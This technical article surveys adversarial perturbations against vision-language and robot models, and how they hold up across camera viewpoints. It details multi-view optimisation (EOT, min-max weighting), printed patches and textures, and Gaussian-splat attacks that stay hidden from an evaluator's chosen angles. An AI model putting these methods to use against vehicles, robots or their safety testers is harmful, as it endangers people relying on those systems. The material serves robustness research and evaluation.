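# Multi-view training of adversarial perturbations and their effect from unseen camera viewpoints in vision-language models

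## Vision-language models, adversarial perturbations and camera viewpoints

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, or to the surface of an object, computed to make a machine-learning model err. Much of the early research dealt with single images. Outside the laboratory, the camera moves, as when a car drives past a sign or a robot arm swings its own camera over a table, and a pattern that misleads the model from one position often fails from another. Multi-view optimisation is meant to prevent this by computing one perturbation from several camera positions together. People judging a model's safety also need to know whether the perturbation works from positions not used in the computation, because they cannot test every position.

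Vision-language models (VLMs) relate images to text. Some score how well an image matches a sentence, and others answer questions about an image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

### From picture to score, word or movement

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a scoring model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training moved the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

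To classify a picture, the user writes one text for each possible class, for instance "A photo of a dog", and compares the embeddings. If $u$ is the embedding of the picture and $v_k$ that of the text for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model prefers the best match. Radford and colleagues let training choose the temperature but capped the factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity makes one class about seven times as probable as its rival, so the answer can hang on a small turn of the image embedding. The method needs no training examples of the classes. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy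 without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training pictures.

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. It cuts a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$ yields 196. The encoder flattens each patch into a vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a code for its position. The layers that follow let every patch exchange information with every other. Note that the grid belongs to the picture and not to the object in it. When the camera moves, the same scratch on the same mug lands in a different patch, or in a different part of one. (These squares have nothing to do with the "adversarial patch" described below, an unlucky clash of terms.)

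A generative VLM, which answers in words, feeds the output of such an encoder into a language model. In the typical arrangement described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network compresses each two-by-two block of the vision encoder's features into one token, and a large language model processes these visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question. Any change a perturbation makes to the encoder's features therefore reaches the language model directly.

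VLAs also output movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. The model takes one image and an instruction and outputs seven numbers describing how the arm should move. Its developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary, so the model produces movements the same way it produces words. Many newer VLAs instead use a separate module that generates continuous movements. Still, almost every current VLA takes its vision encoder and language model from a VLM, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. When a robot has several cameras, the encoder processes each image separately and the model joins the resulting tokens into one sequence.

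A perturbation that works on a VLM's encoder won't necessarily work on a robot model built from that VLM, because the encoder may change during training. OpenVLA reports that the vision encoder needed further training on robot data to get good performance, so the encoder in the finished robot model differs from the original.

### The perturbation and its budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. "Small" needs a definition, and this is the perturbation's budget. The commonest budget is a number $\epsilon$ that no pixel value may exceed in its change, written $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for a perturbation $\eta$. Within that limit, Goodfellow and colleagues computed a perturbation in a single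 step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $J$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$. Because $x + \eta$ must still be a picture, the usual procedure clips it to the valid range of pixel values, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

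Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why so slight a change can do harm. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the budget $\epsilon$ stays fixed, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same amplitude has no such effect on average, because its contributions cancel. In their best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 per value, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit picture, changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. The formula is only an approximation for deep networks, which are not linear, so attacks often repeat the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that takes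 several smaller steps, clips the result to the budget and gets better results than the single step. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

All this assumes white-box access, meaning that whoever computes the gradient knows the model's architecture and weights. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model with public weights, such as OpenVLA. A perturbation computed on one model may have less effect on another whose weights are hidden. This transfer between models is distinct from transfer between camera positions.

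### Where the perturbation lives

A perturbation needs a carrier, and the choice of carrier largely settles what a change of camera position can do to it.

Adversarial image noise changes the pixel values of a picture after the camera has taken it, and leaves the scene itself unchanged. The noise therefore doesn't follow an object when the camera moves. To test it from another viewpoint, a researcher adds the same array of numbers to a new picture, where it may fall on different parts of the object.

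A flat patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the scene. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printed patches that an attacker can place anywhere in the camera's field of view to make a classifier ignore the other objects and report a chosen class. The pattern is meant to be conspicuous, so it makes more sense to limit the area it covers than the change per pixel.

Perturbations can also be carried by the texture of a three-dimensional surface. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attack VLAs by recolouring the objects that a simulated robot handles. They represent each object as a mesh of points and triangles wrapped in a texture, and they change the texture but not the shape. To choose the changes, they compute a gradient from the robot's action back through the camera image to the texture. The step from image to texture uses a differentiable renderer, which is software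 that draws a 3D scene and passes gradients from the image back to the texture.

Chen and colleagues call flat patches "inherently view-specific" and textures inherently robust to changes of viewpoint. The contrast holds best for patches pasted into the image file, which behave much like noise when the camera moves. A patch printed and stuck to a table changes with perspective just as a texture does. Attachment to a surface also does not seem to be enough by itself to make a perturbation robust, since Chen and colleagues still optimise their texture over several sampled views at each moment of the robot's task. No single camera position shows the whole texture, because part of it is on the far side of the object.

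### Describing a viewpoint

A viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. If the camera points at the object, three numbers describe the viewpoint. Azimuth is the horizontal angle around the object, elevation is the angle above or below the horizontal, and distance is how far the camera is from the object. In a frontal view, the camera points straight at the front of the object or, for a flat patch, along the line perpendicular to its surface. Azimuth and elevation are then zero by convention.

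Studies sample these numbers in different ways. Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *One Noise to Rule Them All*, rendered five objects from ten directions each, with camera angles spread over a sphere around the object and some random deviation. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) varied the camera's distance and pitch angle. Its attack succeeded in 78% of cases at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres, which the paper attributes to the texture appearing coarser from farther away. Distance therefore deserves attention, though discussions of viewpoint tend to focus on angles. All three numbers may change within one task on a robot. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested models that use a main camera and one on the robot's wrist, whose viewpoint shifts as the arm moves.

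A viewpoint is seen if the optimisation used it to compute the perturbation, and unseen otherwise. Ergezer and colleagues, for example, computed their noise on five of the ten images of an object and tested it on the other five. The terms refer only to how the perturbation was computed, so CLIP's training data may well contain thousands of photographs from an unseen viewpoint.

In *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) found that adversarial noise greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy from unseen camera positions, but markedly less than from the original ones. They added the noise to photographs of eight objects, built a 3D model of each object from the altered photographs, and tested whether CLIP could identify the object in new images of that model. CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 12.5% at the camera positions of the original photographs, and from 91.2% to 35.4%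 at held-back positions. The comparison used only six held-back positions per object, and the noise was computed for each photograph separately, so the results show the effect without multi-view optimisation.

### Two meanings of "multi-view adversarial training"

The phrase "multi-view adversarial training" can refer to two nearly opposite activities. In the one mainly discussed here, called multi-view optimisation, the model stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts a single perturbation until it raises the model's loss from several viewpoints. A common form of this, expectation over transformation, averages the loss over randomly sampled changes of view, light and scale.

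In the other sense, training changes the model. Goodfellow and colleagues used "adversarial training" this way when they trained a network for handwritten digits on perturbed examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Viewpoint adversarial training trains a model on the camera viewpoints where it does worst, and may involve no perturbation. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that treat the change of viewpoint itself as the attack, with an unaltered object in front of the camera.

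"View" has other meanings that are easily confused with these. Some machine vision papers call several crops of one picture "views". A crop changes the framing and scale, but the camera has not moved, so no hidden side of the object comes into sight and no surface tilts. A perturbation's success across crops is therefore weak evidence that it will work across camera positions. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "multi-view" for another situation, in which the model receives several pictures from different viewpoints at once and mixes up what belongs to which.

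### The practical question

Testing a vision-language model on a perturbed object from a single camera position could mislead an evaluator about how the model would perform from other positions. If the perturbation works only from that position, the test would exaggerate the danger to a moving robot. The model might also pass the test because the perturbation is weak from that position, then fail when the camera moves a metre to the left.

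Models also make mistakes from unfamiliar viewpoints without any attack. Ruan and colleagues found CLIP clearly less accurate on benchmarks of unusual viewpoints than on those that change a picture's style, such as sketches. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of VLAs on LIBERO-Plus, a set of robot tasks, in which changes to the camera cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. An error from an unusual angle is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation caused it until the model has been tested on the unaltered object from the same viewpoint.

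## Why a perturbation made for one view weakens from another

Moving the camera changes both how a pattern appears in the picture and how the model reacts to that picture. A little notation keeps the two apart. For a fixed viewpoint $v$, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write a simple rendering as $M_v x + b_v$, meaning that every pixel is a weighted mixture of colours from the surface texture $x$, plus a background $b_v$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the texture, the picture changes by $M_v \delta$. For small changes, the model's loss then rises by about

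$$\Delta J_v \approx g_v \cdot M_v \delta$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture taken from $v$. Optimising from one viewpoint makes this product large for that viewpoint and no other. From elsewhere, $M_v$ may squeeze, blur, shift or hide the pattern, and $g_v$ comes from a different picture.

### Tilt and the two-pixel limit

Foreshortening makes a flat surface look narrower by a factor of $\cos t$ when it turns away from the camera by an angle $t$. The surface loses only 3% of its apparent width at 15 degrees, but 29% at 45 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees.

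Losing fine detail weakens an adversarial pattern more than losing width does. A camera needs more than two pixels per repeat to record a pattern that alternates between light and dark. For example, a pattern might be 64 pixels wide when seen from the front, with detail that repeats every 3 pixels. At 60 degrees it is 32 pixels wide, and the detail would have to repeat every 1.5 pixels, which is below the limit. Each pixel then averages light and dark areas, and the detail blurs into a nearly even tone. If software shrinks the picture without smoothing it first, a false pattern can appear instead, which in this example would also repeat every 3 pixels but with half as many repeats across the surface. In both cases, the model no longer receives the pattern that the optimiser computed.

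Coarser detail can be resolved at larger viewing angles. Detail that repeats every $p$ pixels from the front stays above the limit while $p \cos t > 2$, which holds up to about 48 degrees for a repeat of 3 pixels, 60 degrees for 4 and 76 degrees for 8. A sign that turns about its vertical axis gets narrower but not shorter, so vertical stripes blur while horizontal ones survive.

The best current measurements on printed patches come from Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They attached patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches were designed to make a vision-transformer classifier output a chosen wrong class. In photographs taken from less than a metre away, the patches succeeded 62.6% of the time at viewing angles under 15 degrees, 30.2% between 15 and 45 degrees, and 0.2% beyond 45 degrees.

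Yuan and Zhang compared these results with a common shortcut: using software to warp a flat image of the patch and paste it into a photograph. The shortcut predicted 59.9% success beyond 45 degrees, where the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can keep much of its frontal appearance when a real one would be too oblique to read, so an evaluator who relies on pasting may report attacks that would fail with a real patch.

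Foreshortening cannot explain one of their results. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patches succeeded most often beyond 45 degrees, at 66.9%. The averages pool seven different objects, so the mix of objects in each range may have contributed. In rendered versions of 59 other scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that rolling the camera around its line of sight weakened the patch less than most other movements. This fits the geometry better, because rolling rotates the image without compressing anything in it.

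### Distance

Distance removes fine detail in the same way, except that it shrinks height as well as width. Doubling the distance halves both, so detail that repeated every 3 pixels would again have to repeat every 1.5. The two effects multiply. If the optimiser worked from distance $d_0$ with the surface facing the camera, detail of period $p$ has a period of

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{d_0}{d} \cdot \cos t$$

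at distance $d$ and tilt $t$. Detail of 8 pixels survives a tilt of 45 degrees, which leaves 5.7, and it survives three times the distance, which leaves 2.7. It does not survive both together, because only 1.9 pixels remain.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that when software resizes a picture for the model, neighbouring colours mix and the fine detail of the patch's pattern fades. They therefore build patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which lose less in resizing.

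Tests with printed patterns do not all agree on the effect of distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back from a printed patch to 9 metres. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports the opposite for an attack on pedestrian detectors. As a person carrying the pattern walked from 5 to 30 metres away, the detectors' confidence fell steadily, although it stayed stable over their normal working range without the pattern. The paper attributes this to the pedestrian, like the pattern, covering fewer pixels at longer distances. Distance therefore weakens both the pattern and the visual evidence for the object, and which loss matters more depends on the pattern and the detector.

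Moving the camera closer can also weaken a perturbation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, note that a distant object fills few pixels, so the renderer reads colours from only scattered points on its texture. The usual procedure updates only those points, so a closer camera also picks up the points between them that were not updated.

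### A different place on the encoder's grid

Even without blur, a perturbation can fail because a new viewpoint shifts it on the vision transformer's patch grid. A perturbation optimised for one patch may depend on filling that patch exactly.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) tested this on DeiT, a family of vision transformers that classify images. The experiment placed an adversarial pattern over one 16-pixel-wide square, then shifted it and counted how many predictions it still changed from right to wrong. On the smallest model, shifting the pattern one pixel sideways or vertically left a fooling rate of about 2.5%, while shifting it 16 pixels, exactly onto the next square, left about 29%. The squares exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The paper's explanation is that an aligned pattern still draws the model's attention to itself, while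 misalignment breaks the pattern up.

Camera movement rarely preserves that alignment. Only one of the 256 possible whole-pixel offsets within a 16-pixel grid aligns the pattern, and any change of scale or tilt misaligns a pattern that spans several squares. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats the need for exact alignment as a serious obstacle to using such patches in real scenes.

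The attack weakens mainly because the pattern moves after it is optimised, rather than because it is misaligned with the grid. When the researchers put patterns at random positions on the slightly larger DeiT-small, the fooling rate fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. They must have optimised these patterns for their misaligned positions, since shifting a finished pattern by one pixel cut the fooling rate on that model to less than 0.3%. The attack was similarly fragile on convolutional networks, an older design without such a grid. Shifted patterns fooled ResNet18 less than 1% of the time, whatever the size of the shift. None of these tests involved a VLM or a real camera, and patterns larger than one square may tolerate shifts better.

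### Surfaces that turn out of sight

Tilt and distance degrade a pattern gradually, but moving the camera far enough around it can take the pattern out of view. A flat patch is no longer visible once the camera passes the plane of its surface. On a solid object, moving the camera hides some of the texture and reveals new texture.

For example, a distant camera sees half of a sphere's surface. If the camera moves around the sphere by an angle $\Delta$, the fraction of the originally visible surface that stays in view is $1 - \Delta/180°$, which is one half at 90° and zero at 180°.

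Liang and colleagues explain that only the visible part of a texture affects the image, so only that part receives a gradient during optimisation. If the optimiser uses a single view, the far side of the object keeps its original colours, and a camera placed there photographs an ordinary object. A sharper image or a closer camera would not help the attack from that side.

### A different gradient

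Even if the pattern stayed sharp and fully visible, it could still fail from a new angle because the model may use other features to recognise the object. For example, a model might identify a mug mainly by its handle from one side and by its rim from another. A texture change that made the handle harder to recognise might not affect recognition of the rim.

The gradients from two views may even oppose each other. For example, slightly brightening one spot of texture might raise the loss by 3 units from the front and lower it by 2 from the side. An optimiser that uses only the front view will brighten the spot, which weakens the attack from the side. Liang and colleagues describe such conflicts as a problem for optimisation, since gradients from different viewpoints can cancel. Gradients from neighbouring viewpoints tend to point the same way.

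The effect of a perturbation also depends on how confident the model was before the attack. If the correct class leads by a wide margin from the front but a narrow one from above, a smaller change in the model's scores may be enough to change its prediction from above. A perturbation can therefore cause more errors from an unusual angle than from the view it was made for, even though it changes the scores less.

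Comparing two models on the same pictures helps separate this effect from geometry. Yuan and Zhang tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on the same range of camera movements around patched traffic signs, and the two resisted the patches at different viewpoints. The tilt, size and visibility of the sign were the same for both, so the models themselves must account for at least part of the difference. The viewpoints found to be dangerous for one model may therefore not be the same for another.

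### The dispute of 2017

Researchers disagreed early on about whether a moving camera makes adversarial examples harmless. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that it largely does for self-driving cars. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign, and used three methods to compute perturbations against YOLO, a widely used object detector. The single-step and iterative methods could change each pixel value by up to 51 out of 255, a high limit that should have favoured the attack. The third, L-BFGS, penalises the perturbation's size instead of fixing a limit. The researchers then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

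| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single-step perturbation | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative perturbation | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS perturbation | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the iterative perturbation cut detections by more than half, but at a metre and a half it made practically no difference. However, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent.

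A perturbation can also get stronger as the camera moves away. In another part of the experiment, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 other signs. With the single-step method, recognition was 70% of the rate for unaltered prints at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to the coarser pattern, which was easier to make out from farther away. In their account, a perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens when the camera is closer or farther away.

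They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. It once labelled one a sports ball in two frames, but recognised it in all the others. Because the errors were brief, Lu and colleagues suggested that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames. They had less evidence on angle, and acknowledged that its role needed a proper experiment. In one laboratory test, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a poster, the detector labelled the perturbed sign a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from the rest.

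Each of these perturbations was made from a single picture, with no attempt to keep it working when the view changed. The results are good evidence that such perturbations are fragile, but they reveal little about what an attacker who plans for a moving camera could do. Lu and colleagues themselves asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

Athalye (2017) answered about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a short post published by OpenAI. The post first confirmed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. A classifier mistook an altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but magnifying the picture by a factor of 1.002, which widens a 300-pixel picture by 0.6 pixels, restored the correct answer. Athalye then optimised a perturbation over many random scales, rotations and shifts, and the new picture kept fooling the classifier under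 changes of those kinds. The picture was still a flat digital image, so the test did not cover tilt or the hidden sides of an object.

Athalye and colleagues extended the approach to solid objects. They chose 20 random wrong classes for each of ten 3D models, including a turtle, a sofa and a taxi, and optimised a texture for each of the 200 pairs by expectation over transformation. They then tested each texture on 100 newly sampled poses with the image classifier Inception v3. On average, the classifier assigned the chosen wrong class in 83.4% of poses and the correct class in 1.1%. It classified the unaltered objects correctly in 68.8% of poses. Results varied considerably between textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points.

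They also had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving the camera up and down. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was right in 2%. For the baseball, which was designed to be classified as an espresso, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

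This refutes the idea that changing the viewpoint is a defence in itself. It does not overturn the measurements of Lu and colleagues, since the two groups tested different things:

- The turtle and the baseball had adversarial colour all over, while the stop signs were flat.
- The classifier had to name one object that dominated the picture. A detector must also find the object in a scene.
- In the optimisation and the rendered tests, the camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. The printed stop signs faced a factor of three.

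The rendered poses were not the ones used to compute the texture, but they came from the same range. Athalye and colleagues state that their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range, and that a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible perturbation.

Three of the four people who made the original claim soon revised their position on detectors as well. Their December 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), presented physical objects that fooled detectors, though only with large perturbations. Flat patterns have continued to work from a limited range of angles. *AngleRoCL* (2025) describes most adversarial patches for stop signs as effective only at fixed or narrow ranges of angle.

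### View dependence made on purpose

An attacker may also want a pattern to work only from some angles, so that it passes inspection from the others. Gaussian splatting, a recent way of storing 3D scenes, makes this fairly easy. It represents a scene as many small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs called splats. Each splat has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour, and the colour can change with the viewing direction to reproduce reflections and shading. The usual setup describes each of the three colour channels with nine smooth functions of direction, called spherical harmonics, so each splat stores 27 colour values.

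Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used the feature for an attack called CLOAK. They rendered a car from 210 camera angles and built a splat scene from the images. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 overhead views, and displayed a stop sign in 20 views from directly behind. YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead ones.

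Those counts probably overstate the road texture's effect, because they include no unaltered car seen from overhead. YOLOv8 seems to struggle with such views anyway. In *ComplicitSplat*, a follow-up by the same group (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), YOLOv8 scored an average precision of only about 0.32 on an unaltered car from above. *ComplicitSplat* deals with this problem by counting only views in which a detector had found the unaltered object.

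ComplicitSplat starts from a finished scene file, such as one downloaded from a public website. The attacker renders about 25 views within a chosen range of angles, alters them with an image generator, and retrains the scene to match. The retraining also penalises any change in the other views. Without that penalty, the harmful look spreads to them, because the functions that set colour by viewing direction cannot change abruptly from one angle to the next. In a scene with a horse, views just outside the chosen range differed from the original by 0.363 on a standard perceptual measure without the penalty and by 0.065 with it.

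Across six detectors combined, a car disguised as grass went unrecognised in 65.4% of the counted views, and one disguised as road in 50.7%. For a stop sign altered to look like a clock or a football, the figures were 58.6% and 40.3%. Results for single detectors ranged from 11% to 100%. When Hull and colleagues made the colour functions independent of direction, the grass disguise stayed about as strong from the chosen angles. The directional colour hides the attack from other angles but adds little to its strength.

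Both attacks are more visible than the faint perturbations described earlier. From above, the car looks like grass or road, and a person could see this too. The results are confined to digital scenes, and Hull and colleagues leave printed objects to future work. The risk is to people who use shared scene files to train or test robots and vehicles. A crude physical version is still possible without directional colour, because nobody standing on the street can see a pattern painted on the roof of a van.

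### What a handful of views can miss

The counts from CLOAK illustrate how easily a small test can miss content that appears only from some angles. The road and stop-sign textures together take up nearly half of the 210 camera angles, but an evaluator who picks three at random still has about a 14% chance of seeing only the normal car. The stop sign appears in only 20 angles, so an evaluator who picks five at random misses it 60% of the time and needs 28 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

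However, evaluators rarely pick angles at random. A natural choice is a ring of positions at eye level, which excludes overhead views. Adding more pictures from the same range makes the result for that range more precise but doesn't test other viewpoints.

In ComplicitSplat, the attacker also decides which views must stay normal, so an attacker who knows an evaluator's fixed camera positions could keep exactly those views normal. Choosing new positions for each test and keeping them private until then would prevent this. Spacing the positions closely should also help, because smooth colour functions make it hard to confine a harmful appearance to a very narrow range of angles.

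## Optimising one perturbation over many views

Multi-view optimisation uses the same gradient method as a single-image attack, but it also needs a range of viewpoints to sample from.

### From several pictures to one update

The procedure repeats six steps, often thousands of times:

1. Choose $K$ viewpoints from the range.
2. Form a picture of the object from each viewpoint, with the current perturbation on it.
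3. Run the model on each picture and compute its loss. With CLIP, the loss can be the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With a VLA, it can be the distance between the robot's action and its action for the unaltered object.
4. Trace each loss back to the perturbation, which gives one gradient per view.
5. Average the gradients and move the perturbation a small step in that direction.
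6. Project the perturbation back into its budget, for example by cutting any value beyond the limit back to the limit.

For a texture, the matrix $M_v$ introduced above turns a texture change $\delta$ into a picture change $M_v\delta$, and $g_v$ is the gradient with respect to the picture. One round of the procedure is then

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{v_k}^{\top} g_{v_k}\right)$$

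where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The transposed matrix $M_v^{\top}$ runs the rendering backwards. It passes each pixel's gradient to the texture points that gave the pixel its colour, in the same proportions. If only 4 of 40 views show the underside of a bumper, its gradient is the sum of 4 contributions divided by 40, so it tends to change slowly.

Image noise needs no such matrix, because the optimiser can average the gradients pixel by pixel.

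### One view, the average or the worst view

Step 5 averages the views, but there are other ways to combine them. Three objectives are common, with $J_v(\delta)$ as the model's loss from viewpoint $v$ and $v_0$ as the frontal view:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What it favours | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frontal view | $J_{v_0}(\delta)$ | The strongest effect from the front | No control over other views |
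| Average over $K$ views | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_{v_k}(\delta)$ | A large total effect, wherever it is easiest to get | $K$ times the computation, and difficult views may stay unaffected |
| Worst view | $\min_k J_{v_k}(\delta)$ | The view where the perturbation does least | Some of the effect from easy views, and a less stable optimisation |

Suppose the optimiser must choose among three patterns. From the front, left, right and above, pattern A produces losses of 9, 2, 1 and 0, pattern B produces 6, 6, 5 and 1, and pattern C produces 4, 4, 3 and 3. The frontal objective selects A. The average objective selects B, which has the highest mean loss, 4.5, but little effect from above. The worst-view objective selects C, which is weaker than B from three of the four views.

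Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the average objective with randomly drawn views. Athalye and colleagues wrote it for a targeted attack:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is a random transformation from the chosen distribution $T$, which for a solid object means rendering it with a random pose, distance, lighting and background. The first term rewards confidence in the chosen wrong class. The second replaces the fixed budget with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on how different the object looks, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people. The penalty applies to the pictures and not to the texture, so changing a spot that no sampled view shows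 adds no penalty.

Each step estimates the average over the infinitely many possible poses from a random batch. Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses per step. To save rendering time, they reused up to 80% of them from the previous step, so at least 8 were new each time.

A perturbation can increase the average loss without increasing the success rate. When CLIP's loss from one view reaches 5, the correct class has a probability of 0.7% and the answer is almost certainly wrong already. Raising that loss to 10 adds as much to the average as raising the loss from 1 to 2 in each of five other views, but it produces no new error.

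Most papers call the worst-view objective "min-max". They define the loss so that a high value means the attack is failing, and then minimise the maximum over views. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connected it to the average by giving each picture a weight. In the notation used here, they solve

$$\max_\delta\,\min_{w}\; \sum_k w_k J_{v_k}(\delta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_k \left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

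where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. With a very large $\gamma$, all weights stay equal and the result is the EOT average. With $\gamma$ at zero, all the weight goes to the single worst picture. Wang and colleagues warn that this extreme makes the optimisation unstable and generalises less well, since the worst picture can change from one step to the next. They use a value in between and update the perturbation and the weights in turn.

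They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using six versions of each picture: the original, two mirror images, a change of brightness, a change of contrast curve and a crop. Across four classifiers, perturbations trained with equal weights fooled the model on all six versions of 56% to 72% of the pictures, and those trained with adjusted weights did so for 60% to 77%. The average success rate rose by less than 1.5 percentage points. None of the six versions involves moving the camera, so the experiment supports the principle more than its use across camera viewpoints.

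The worst-case objective can lower the success rate per picture when one perturbation cannot fool the model on all of them. In another test, Wang and colleagues made one perturbation for each group of ten different pictures. On GoogLeNet, adjusting the weights raised the share of groups in which all ten pictures fooled the model from 0.4% to 2.4%, but lowered the success rate per picture from 59% to 45%. An attacker who needs a passing car to make only one mistake would do better with the average objective.

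The worst-view objective also fails if the range includes a view from which the pattern is invisible. For a flat patch, the worst view is then the one from behind, where the gradient is zero, so the optimisation cannot update the patch.

### Carrying the gradient back to the surface

Steps 2 and 4 require a way of forming pictures that also works in reverse. The choice depends on the carrier.

For a flat patch, a homography is enough. This is a 3-by-3 matrix $H$ that maps a point $(p, q)$ on the patch to its place in the picture:

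$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ c \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{picture position} = \left(\frac{a}{c}, \frac{b}{c}\right)$$

Dividing by $c$ makes the far edge of a tilted patch shorter than the near one. The positions of the four corners determine the whole matrix, so a researcher can recover it from a photograph without a 3D model. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, did this for video. They chose a roughly flat area on an object, tracked points on it from frame to frame, and computed a homography for each frame. They also made a mask that removes the parts of the patch hidden behind hands or outside the picture. With the mask $m$ and the warped patch $W_H(\delta)$, the perturbed frame is

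$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot W_H(\delta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradient returns through the same warp. A homography gets the perspective right, but it does not by itself reproduce glare, shadow or camera blur. The pasted patches that Yuan and Zhang found misleading at steep angles show how much a flat warp can leave out.

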